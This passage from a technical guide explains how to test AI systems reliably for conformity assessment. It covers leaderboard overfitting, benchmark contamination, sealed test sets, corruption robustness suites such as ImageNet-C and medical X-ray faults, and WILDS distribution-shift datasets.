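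2. A new version scores 0.89. The improvement is smaller than the step, so the organiser reports 0.88 again.
3. Another version scores 0.925. The improvement is larger than the step, so the organiser rounds the score to the nearest multiple of 0.02 and reports 0.92, which becomes the new best.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.02 the reported best can rise only about fifty times, however many versions the developers submit. The developers therefore learn little about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the reported best grows no faster than roughly the cube root of log(kn)/n. They also describe a version that sets the step automatically from the difference between the two models' errors on each case. On 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

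Contestants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A provider with several development teams should therefore keep one record for all of them.

### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Both remedies guard against a worst case that ordinary development may never approach. To check whether it does, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had tuned models on the original test images for almost a decade. The team took new images from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested models that had been developed without these images.

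Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and on ImageNet a model's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point lead would grow to 11.1 points. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost the most, because researchers had had longer to tune them. Instead, they lost slightly less than the older models. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could still have lowered every model's score by the same amount.

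Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided having to rebuild a data set by using Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random, shows contestants their scores on one part and withholds their scores on the other part until the competition ends. The gap between the two scores is therefore a fairly direct measure of adaptive overfitting. The study covered 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 scored by accuracy, the average gap was within about 2 percentage points in either direction. The top submissions showed some signs of overfitting, usually of less than 1 point.

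The remaining five competitions had larger gaps. One had a split that was not truly random. Three had 90, 100 and 209 cases in one part of the test set, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, and they question whether limiting test-set reuse makes machine learning more reliable.

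These results are reassuring for large benchmarks but less so for the X-ray provider, whose 400 positive cases from ten hospitals resemble the exceptions. Kaggle's contestants also knew that a hidden test would decide the winner, so they had reason not to trust the public score too much. A stable ranking is of limited use in conformity assessment, where the score itself has to meet a threshold. A model that had to score 80% would have passed on the old ImageNet images and failed on the new ones.

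### The dispute over the ImageNet drop

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models did not generalize even to this small change. They had tried to match the difficulty of the original images by asking online workers whether each image showed the object in its label. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on new images matched on this measure, but rose by 2.1 points on those with the highest selection frequencies.

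Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching itself made the new set harder. With only about ten workers per image, some ambiguous images receive a high selection frequency by chance. The pool of new candidates contained more ambiguous images than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered them out. A new image with a measured frequency of 75% was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same measured frequency to be an ambiguous image that had scored high by chance.

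To check, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although in the original measurements it had been slightly higher for the new set. After correcting for the difference, they attributed 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop to the matching and left 3.6 points unexplained, plus or minus 1.5. The correction depends on a statistical model, and a simpler method left 4.6 points unexplained. The unexplained part could come from other differences between the images or from adaptive overfitting.

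The second explanation is more convincing for most of the drop, because it predicted the result of the new measurement. It also applies when a provider replaces a used test set. If the provider relies on one radiologist's quick impression to match the difficulty of the new films to the old ones, the new set may be easier or harder than intended. A second, independent reading of the selected films would reveal this.

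### Public test items in training data

A test set can lose its independence from a model even if the developers never look at a score. Companies train large language models on text from across the web, which includes many public benchmarks and their answers. A provider might build a tool for ranking job applicants on such a model and then test it on public examples that were already in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

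The position paper *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for contamination, and that an audit of Llama 2 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. But a flagged item does not necessarily raise a model's score. *IronLLM* (2026) compares a model's results on original and cleaned benchmarks and finds that most differences are within 2.5 points and that a few scores improve after cleaning.

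The effect of contamination depends on the amount of exposure. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more. Altered versions of test items can raise scores almost as much as exact copies, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026).

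### How to detect contamination

There are several ways to look for contamination, and each needs different access.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search for word sequences that the test and training data share | The training data | Misses paraphrases and translations |
| Check whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to test items | The model's word probabilities | The signal is weak in many large models |
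| Show part of an item and see whether the model completes it word for word | Access to the model | A model may benefit from an item without reciting it |
| Compare scores on old and newly written items | New items of equal difficulty | Harder new items can look like evidence of contamination |

The result of the first method depends on how long a shared sequence must be to count as overlap. *HRM-Text* (2026) calculates the share of each test item's tokens (words or parts of words) that belong to a sequence also found in the training data. Items below 20% count as clean and those at 80% or more as dirty. For one model on the reading benchmark DROP, there was a significant effect with sequences of 13 tokens but not with 20. The model still scored 81.1 on the items with no overlap. As with a pass mark, the tester should choose the length before seeing the result.

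Providers that buy a model usually cannot search its training data, so they have to rely on weaker methods. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) finds that current methods cannot consistently verify that a model trained on a benchmark. They also cannot reliably tell whether it used the benchmark's official training part, which is legitimate, or the test part, which is not. The paper recommends relying mainly on records of where the training data came from. A clean result can also soon go out of date, because a later version of the model may train on the same items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore advises auditors to record the time between a benchmark's release and the end of the model's training data, along with the detector's false alarms.

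### Two cases from 2026

In SWE-bench Verified, AI systems try to fix real software faults, and automatic tests check their solutions. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI also audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

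Moen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* that the audit also found evidence of training on the benchmark's solutions in every major frontier model, among them Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. This training raises the score while flawed tests lower it, so nobody can recover the true figure from the total.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines 20 benchmarks and finds that some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A provider that starts from a public base model may therefore have a contaminated model before doing any training of its own.

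### Keeping a test set independent

The safest arrangement is to seal the final test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping the test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. In a company, someone outside the development team could hold the films and labels, receive a frozen version of the software and run the test. The developers still need feedback while they work, and *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a useful four-way split: training data, ordinary validation data, a second validation set that returns only a summary score, and the final test set.

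The custodian should log every access, with the date, the software version, who asked and what they received. The last item matters because a list of missed films reveals far more about the test set than a score does, and a score reveals more than a "fail". The log lets an assessor see whether the submitted result was the first or the fiftieth, and it complements the dated test reports that Annex IV requires.

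After a failed attempt, the provider should test the corrected version on fresh data, since the old films now serve as validation data. This is easier if the provider collects enough films for two tests at the start, splits the patients at random and seals one half as a reserve. Both halves then come from the same source, which avoids the difficulty that Recht and colleagues faced.

If fresh data are too expensive, the provider can plan for several attempts and let the custodian reveal only whether each one passed. Dwork and colleagues use a similar idea in a second algorithm. A developer who hears only "fail" learns nothing else from the test that could guide the next version, so the planned attempts count as fixed in advance. The provider can then divide the 2.5% risk of error among them. With two attempts, z rises from 1.96 to 2.24, and the lower bound for 360 of 400 detections falls only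 from 0.867 to 0.861. With fifty attempts, the bound falls to 0.840, and the software would need 364 detections to pass. These figures treat the films as independent, so the provider must still allow for clustering by hospital.

The best protection against contamination is to use private or newly collected items. Recent publication is not enough, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out, and a new item may repeat older material. Before sending items to another company's model, the provider should obtain a guarantee that the company will not train on them. *M-GATE* (2026) lists such guarantees among the proposed defences, and its own test set is private. However, outsiders cannot reproduce results from a private test set. This matters less in a conformity assessment when a notified body takes part, because it can examine the items in confidence. Under self-assessment, the log and the stored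 items are the main evidence an authority could check later.

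## Testing on corrupted inputs

A sealed test set prevents overfitting, but it contains only the faults that happened to occur when the ten hospitals took their films. If only 12 of the 400 films with a collapsed lung are badly underexposed, the provider can say very little about underexposure. A corruption test supplies more examples by degrading good films in a controlled way, to imitate accidental faults rather than deliberate attacks. The films already have labels, so the provider can turn one test set into dozens with little extra work.

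### How ImageNet-C works

Most corruption tests follow the design of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that degrade ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
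- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 degraded versions of every image. The collection is called ImageNet-C.

To score a model on one corruption, researchers add up its error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for a reference model. The result is the corruption error:

CE = (sum of the model's errors) / (sum of the reference model's errors)

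Dividing a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early neural network, makes the corruptions comparable, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), usually given as a percentage.

A model that makes few errors on clean images can have a low mCE even if corruption hurts it badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error at every severity:

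relative CE = (sum of the model's errors − 5 × its clean error) / (the same for the reference model)

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose the X-ray provider compares two versions of its software on noisy films, with an older product as the reference. The table shows the share of collapsed lungs that each of the three misses.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
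|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| Version A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| Version B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.90 |

Version A does better on corruption error (CE), scoring 1.75/2.50 = 0.70 against version B's 1.90/2.50 = 0.76, because it misses fewer collapsed lungs overall. Version B does better on relative CE, scoring (1.90 − 0.90)/(2.50 − 1.00) = 0.67 against A's (1.75 − 0.50)/(2.50 − 1.00) = 0.83, because its performance drops less as the noise grows.

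The same thing happened with real models. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, had an mCE of 76.7% against AlexNet's 100%, but its relative mCE was 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two.

Neither ratio is a good pass mark for a conformity assessment. Version B has the better relative score but misses 18% of collapsed lungs even on clean films, so it falls short of the minimum sensitivity of 0.85. A weak reference product would also make both versions look good. The provider should set its pass mark in plain sensitivity and specificity, and use the relative score to identify which faults reduce performance most.

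Severity numbers can also be an unreliable guide to how much a corruption changes an image. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured this change for each ImageNet-C program using, among other measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the degraded image is closer to the original. At severity 3, the PSNR was 26.7 decibels for JPEG compression and 12.3 for fog. For elastic distortion, it rose from 12.8 at severity 2 to 18.7 at severity 3, so by this measure the higher setting changed the images less. PSNR does not measure how hard an image is to classify, but these differences are large enough that "robust up to severity 3" means little unless the provider also names the program and its settings.

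### When the corruptions are familiar

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the benchmark's own corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. But developers routinely alter their training images at random, a technique called data augmentation, and some of these alterations closely resemble the benchmark's corruptions. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur.

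Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how error on corrupted images depends on the similarity between those images and the training images. They combined nine simple alterations into 512 training schemes for a small image benchmark. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error was clearly lower when the training scheme could produce images resembling the corruption (rank correlation above 0.6), even if only a small share of the training images did.

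They then built a second suite, ImageNet-C-bar, by writing 30 new corruptions and choosing the ten least like the originals. They adjusted the difficulty so that a model with standard training had nearly the same error on both suites, 58.1% on the original and 57.7% on the new one. A model trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, had an error of 49.3% on the original suite but 56.6% on the new one, so its advantage over standard training shrank from 8.8 percentage points to 1.1. The advantage of AugMix, which blends several kinds of alteration, fell from 8.9 points to 5.3. Broad augmentation can therefore give a model some general robustness, but a score on one suite does not show how much.

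Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the corruption types as a data set, with some for development and others for the final test. Fifteen types are a very small sample of everything that can go wrong with an image. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for development do not solve this problem, because they resemble the original 15. The X-ray provider could give its developers some types of fault and have the custodian of the test set withhold others.

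The training data of large models may include the corruptions even if nobody augmented it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is no longer an out-of-distribution test for models trained on web-scale image collections, which are full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They found images resembling those in ImageNet-C in LAION, one such collection. They also designed six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The FID, a standard statistical distance between image collections, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and the new images.

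Li and colleagues tested 58 models. Many did well on ImageNet-C at every severity, but accuracy fell much faster on the new distortions. The lower scores might only mean that the new images are harder, so the distance measurement is better evidence that they are less familiar.

Research groups now often use several suites together. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, reports results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, a set of 12 corruptions that take account of scene depth, and a corrupted version of the newer ImageNet test images.

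Testing a product on the kinds of corruption it was trained on is not always a flaw. If hospitals compress their films, the provider should train on compressed films, and a good score on held-out compressed films is sound evidence that the software handles compression, though not that it can handle unforeseen faults. A provider that wants to claim general robustness needs to test on corruptions unlike any in the training data, which is hard to ensure with a purchased model.

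### Do gains on synthetic faults carry over?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These included synthetic corruptions and natural shifts, meaning unaltered photographs that researchers had collected in a different way.

More accurate models usually do better under any shift, so Taori and colleagues separated accuracy from robustness. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on shifted images and another from 90% to 76%. The second still has the higher score, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, using models without special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

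effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from the standard test

They then compared effective robustness on corruptions with effective robustness on the new ImageNet photographs of Recht and colleagues. The correlation was only 0.24, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. Most techniques for improving robustness brought little or no benefit on natural shifts. Training on more varied data sometimes helped, but the gains were small. A year later, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported larger gains from training on web images and their captions, which closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy.

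*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on 15 synthetic corruptions with their scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. The correlation between the average scores was 0.76.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, so part of the correlation they found may come from better models doing better on everything. Their real photographs also had visible faults much like the synthetic ones, whereas those in Taori's comparison were ordinary pictures. There is no obvious reason why performance on images with synthetic snow would predict performance on ordinary pictures.

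Even with matching faults, the correlation varied from 0.87 between synthetic and real snow to 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between synthetic brightness changes and real night scenes. A provider should therefore check each simulation against some real examples. If the X-ray software misses 12% of collapsed lungs on simulated underexposed films but 25% on real ones, the simulation is missing something present in the real films. Shifts between hospitals need separate tests because hospitals differ in much more than image quality.

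### A suite for the X-ray software

ImageNet-C includes frost and snow, which do not occur in radiology images, and omits some faults that do. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it contains no rotations, translations or occlusions. Medical suites are more relevant. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) uses faults specific to each type of imaging, such as the black corners that a skin microscope leaves in a picture. MediMeta-C, introduced in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), applies seven general types of corruption to high-resolution medical images, including chest X-rays.

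A provider can use these suites for comparison, but its own should start from the risk analysis that Article 9 requires. For the X-ray software, that analysis might identify four faults:

| Fault | Possible cause | Unit of severity | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | Dose too low for the patient's size | Share of the normal dose | 75%, 50%, 25% |
| Rotation | Crooked detector under a patient in bed | Degrees | 2, 5, 10, 20 |
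| Compression | Saving space in the archive | Compression ratio | 10:1, 20:1, 50:1 |
| Cropping | X-ray beam set too narrow | Centimetres lost at the edge | 1, 2, 4 |

Reporting corruption levels in physical units, rather than as "severity 3", lets a hospital compare the results with its own equipment. The levels here are invented, but a real provider should take them from its customers' records, perhaps using the median, the 95th percentile and the worst case that staff still accept. If 99% of films are within 6 degrees of upright, a test at 45 degrees provides little evidence of how the system will perform in use.

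**Underexposure.** Digital X-ray systems usually adjust brightness automatically, and a low dose mainly adds noise, so darkening an image simulates underexposure poorly. To simulate the noise, Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, took 15 X-rays of a dummy with tissue-like materials at different doses and voltages. They measured how the noise varied with brightness and added similar noise to real chest X-rays. They then tested 14 models, covering seven findings at two image sizes, at simulated doses of half and a quarter of the original. The AUC never changed by more than 0.014.

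This result is reassuring, but it isn't enough evidence for software that detects collapsed lungs. Erenstein and colleagues excluded that condition because 30 of 100 sampled films that showed it also showed a chest drain, the shortcut described earlier. Their models used images of at most 254 by 305 pixels, and shrinking a film removes much of the noise. The AUC also doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. If noise lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same while the software missed more cases at its factory setting. The provider should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity at that setting.

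Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (*Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, 2026) tested a commercial product on uncompressed and compressed X-rays of 335 patients who had surgery for lung nodules. The product found 188 nodules (56.1%) on the uncompressed images, 184 (54.9%) at 10:1 compression and 175 (52.2%) at 50:1. The drop at 50:1 was statistically significant in a paired comparison. False positives also fell, from 13% to 10%, so a provider that measured only false positives would have concluded that compression helped.

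Kohzai and colleagues consider 10:1 acceptable and 50:1 unsuitable. Finding no significant difference at 10:1 does not prove that there is none, so a provider still needs to test whether the drop stays within a preset limit. If the software passes at 10:1 but fails at 50:1, the provider can state a maximum ratio in the instructions for use.

Rotating the digital image imitates a crooked detector, but not a patient whose body is twisted to one side, because twisting the body changes which organs overlap on the film. The provider needs real films of twisted patients to test for that. Cropping is easy to simulate, but it can remove the part of the lung that shows the collapse.

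The provider should apply each fault at the point where it would arise, before the software prepares the image for analysis. In *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*, the AUC after the same strong contrast change was 0.821 with one preparation method and 0.565 with another. A test that added the fault after preparation would miss this difference.

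### Does the correct label survive?

A corruption test assumes that corrupting the input doesn't change the right answer. AESIA gives the example of a photograph of a car, which should still be classified as a car after a 5-degree rotation. Stronger corruptions can break this assumption. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity because it often hides the object completely. Becker and colleagues also warn that if a distortion moves an object but not the box marked around it, a program that locates the object correctly is scored as wrong.

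Li and colleagues checked their distortions in two ways. Nineteen people classified the images in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat them. The researchers also trained one model on the distorted images, which raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers, so the images still contained usable information. Training on distorted images is a weaker check for medical images, because a model may learn to rely on clues unrelated to the disease.

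For the X-ray software, radiologists should reread the degraded films without seeing the originals or the software's answers. Suppose the provider crops 4 centimetres from each of the 400 positive films and the panel can still see the collapse on 352. The software finds 310 of these and none of the other 48. Its sensitivity is 310/352, or 0.88, for collapses that remain visible, which is what the provider claims, but 310/400, or 0.78, for all the patients. The provider should report both figures, because a hospital can use the second to estimate how many cases it would miss if it accepted such films. Rereading every version would be expensive, so the panel could read all of the severe versions and a random sample of the mild ones.

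### Combined faults and the full curve

Faults often occur together, and only a combined test would reveal their joint effect. An X-ray of a patient in intensive care may be underexposed, crooked and compressed. Suppose underexposure or compression alone lowers sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.88. If the losses added up, the two together would lower it to 0.86, but the real figure might be 0.80 because compression discards fine detail that noise from underexposure has already made faint.

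If each fault also has a "no fault" level, the table above gives 320 combinations. Rather than test them all, the provider can test the six pairs of faults at common levels, plus some larger combinations that occur in hospital records. The program should add noise before cropping or compressing the film, because noise arises in the detector. The test log should record the order of the faults and their settings.

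The results are most useful as a curve of sensitivity and specificity at each severity, because an average can hide a sudden drop. Suppose one product has sensitivities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.69 at five levels of underexposure, and a second has 0.84 at every level, so both average 0.84. If 95% of films in use are at the first three levels, these estimates put the first product above the minimum sensitivity of 0.85 for 95% of films, while the second is below it for all of them.

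The provider can also weight each level by how often it occurs. With shares of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, the first product's average becomes 0.89. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with such weights, although their mCE counts every corruption equally. Weighting can hide a rare but dangerous fault, so the provider should also report the worst result. Agnihotri and colleagues use the worst score across all corruptions as a separate measure.

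A curve can also reveal a limit that belongs in the instructions. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, shrinking and re-enlarging X-rays of a wrist bone did not significantly reduce the detection of fractures until the PSNR fell below 30. Comparing curves may show what the training data lacked. The plant disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* (2026) classified 99.57% of clean test images correctly and tolerated compression and mild blur, but performed much worse with noise and changes in brightness. The paper's explanation is that all the training photographs were taken under controlled lighting.

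Degraded copies of one film form a cluster, like several films of one patient, so the provider should not pool them as if they were new cases. It should calculate a separate confidence interval for each level of degradation and decide in advance which levels the software must pass.

### Text

Tamponi and colleagues note that faults in text can affect characters, words or whole sentences. AESIA illustrates a word-level test with software that identifies false reports to the police. The main concern is that a single keyword might make the system classify a true report as false, so that nobody investigates it properly. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words at random with others from a broad list of Spanish words, and compares the system's answers before and after.

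The test is easy to run and repeat, but badly suited to the risk it addresses. Suppose the system calls any report false if it contains the word "insurance". In a report of 200 words, the test replaces ten, so it has only a 5% chance of replacing that one. The answer would stay the same in about 95% of the altered reports, and the system would look stable. Even with ten altered versions of each report, the chance that at least one replaces the keyword is only about 40%. Replacing suspicious words one at a time, and inserting them into true reports, would be better.

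Random replacement also misses most of the ways real reports vary, such as spelling mistakes, missing accents, dictation errors, regional expressions, and second-language phrasing. Taori and colleagues mention earlier research on language models that found only limited transfer between synthetic and natural word changes. A provider could collect typical errors from past reports and reproduce them at the same rates, then have people paraphrase some reports.

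The labels need checking here too, because replacing "not" or the name of a stolen object can change what a report alleges. The provider must also count correct answers on the altered reports, because a system's answers can be stable but wrong. A system that called every report true would pass AESIA's comparison perfectly.

### Tables of data

For software that ranks job applicants from a form, likely faults include empty fields, misplaced decimal points, mixed-up dates and outdated job codes. The provider can measure severity as the share of forms with a given fault or the number of faults per form, and can estimate both from its customers' error logs.

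The correct output depends on whether the fault changes only the record or also the facts. If someone types 50 years of experience instead of 5, the ranking should ideally stay the same because the applicant hasn't changed. But if the program changes 5 years to 6, the new value could be true of another applicant, and a slightly higher rank may be correct. The provider should therefore keep the original value as the truth and decide before testing what the software should do with an impossible value, since asking a person to check the form may be better than producing any ranking.

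Deleting fields at random can also make a test too easy. If applicants who studied abroad leave the final grades field empty more often than others, missing data will affect them most. A realistic test would delete that field more often for them and then compare the rankings of the two groups.

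## Testing across sites, populations and time: WILDS and similar collections

Hospitals differ in their patients, machines, working habits and labels all at once, and adding noise to images cannot reproduce these combined differences. To see how a system performs under them, developers have to test it on unaltered data from places, groups or periods that its training data covered poorly or not at all. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) brings together ten data sets for this purpose.

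Each data set consists of several domains, meaning sources such as hospitals, cameras, countries or users. In some data sets, the test domains are absent from the training data, as when a hospital buys X-ray software trained only on other hospitals' films. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation. In others, every test domain also occurs in training, though perhaps rarely, and models are usually judged by their score on the domain where they do worst. Researchers call this subpopulation shift, and the X-ray software would face it if only 2% of its training films showed patients under 30.

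Some data sets combine the two. In one, a model identifies land use in satellite photographs. It trains on photographs taken before 2013 and is tested on photographs of the same regions taken from 2016 onwards. Its score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst.

WILDS fixes the split between training and test data so that results are comparable. Most data sets also have a validation set from a third group of domains, which lets developers choose settings on unfamiliar data without using the test domains.

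### Choosing a fair comparison

A model's score of 70% at a new hospital does not show how much of its error comes from the change of hospital. Developers usually compare the score with one on held-out data from the training hospitals, but the new hospital's cases may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of software that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart, so a model might do badly in such a region even if all its training pictures came from there.

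The solution is to keep the test data the same and change the training data. Koh and colleagues describe five possible comparisons:

| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New domains | New domains | Needs a large labelled training set from the new domains |
| Mixed-to-test | Old and new domains | New domains | May understate what is achievable there |
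| Train-to-train | Old domains | Old domains | Confuses the shift with a harder test |
| Average | All groups | All groups, for comparison with the worst | Same |
| Random split | A shuffled mixture | The same mixture | Same |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but none of the ten data sets has enough data for it, so Koh and colleagues used mixed-to-test where they could. For the wheat images, accuracy in the test countries was 63.3% when the training data included images from those countries and 49.6% when it did not. The shift accounts for the 13.7-point difference, because the test was equally hard both times.

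### Camelyon17: tumours in tissue from five hospitals

Camelyon17 is the closest of the ten to a medical product. It starts from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, on which pathologists outlined the tumours. Koh and colleagues prepared and used the data as follows:

1. They cut the slides into small squares of 96 by 96 pixels. A square counts as positive if its centre contains any tumour, and half the squares in each set are positive.
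2. They took 302,436 squares from three hospitals for training and another 33,560 from the same slides as an in-distribution check.
3. They used 34,904 squares from the fourth hospital for validation and 85,054 from the fifth for the test. They chose the fifth because its squares looked the most distinctive. Earlier research suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.
4. They trained the same neural network ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

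Accuracy was 93.2% on the training hospitals' slides, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy at the fifth hospital varied widely across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

The drop of 22.9 points overstates the effect of the shift. The in-distribution squares come from the same slides as the training squares, and adjacent squares share two thirds of their area, so leakage inflates the in-distribution accuracy of 93.2%. The mixed-to-test comparison is more reliable. Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the estimated effect of the shift is about 12 points. The true effect is probably larger, because one slide provides very little training data.

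The size of the drop also depends on how developers choose their model. When Koh and colleagues tuned the network on the training hospitals' slides instead of the fourth hospital's, accuracy rose to 98.7% on those slides but fell to 65.8% at the fifth hospital. The gap grew from 23 to 33 points with the same data and type of network.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a later run that used this second way of choosing. The model scored 96.6% on slides from the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% on slides from two other hospitals. A provider with slides from only one outside hospital could have got either of the last two figures, which are 11 points apart.

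### iWildCam: animals at new cameras

Ecologists monitor wildlife with cameras that take a burst of photographs when something moves. The iWildCam data set has 203,029 of these photographs from 323 cameras in several countries. A model must assign each photograph to one of 182 classes, including "empty".

Koh and colleagues assigned whole cameras at random, 243 to training, 32 to validation and 48 to the test. For the in-distribution test, they used pictures that the training cameras took on other days. They kept each burst in the same split, since its pictures are nearly identical. Because the cameras were assigned at random, they had no reason to expect the test cameras to be harder, and they considered the simple train-to-train comparison adequate.

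| Measure | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% | 4.1 |
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Accuracy depends mostly on the common classes, including empty pictures, which make up about 35% of the total. Judged by accuracy alone, the move to new cameras would look almost harmless, even though recognition of rare species, which ecologists often care about most, got much worse. Koh and colleagues suspect that models learn to expect certain animals at certain places.

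Groups of cameras can differ in difficulty even when they are assigned at random. Accuracy was 62.7% on the 32 validation cameras, nine points lower than on the 48 test cameras, although the model had not been trained on either group. One reason is that the validation cameras took fewer empty pictures.

### The other eight data sets, and those left out

The remaining drops range from 7 to 36 points on scales of 0 to 100:

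| Data set | Task | What changes | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict laboratory results for molecules | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
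| FMoW | Recognise land use | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings | Reviewer | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | Software project | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

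The drops are not directly comparable. For CivilComments and Amazon, the first figure is an average over everyone and the second covers only the people the model serves badly, so the difference reflects unequal performance across people more than the effect of a new place.

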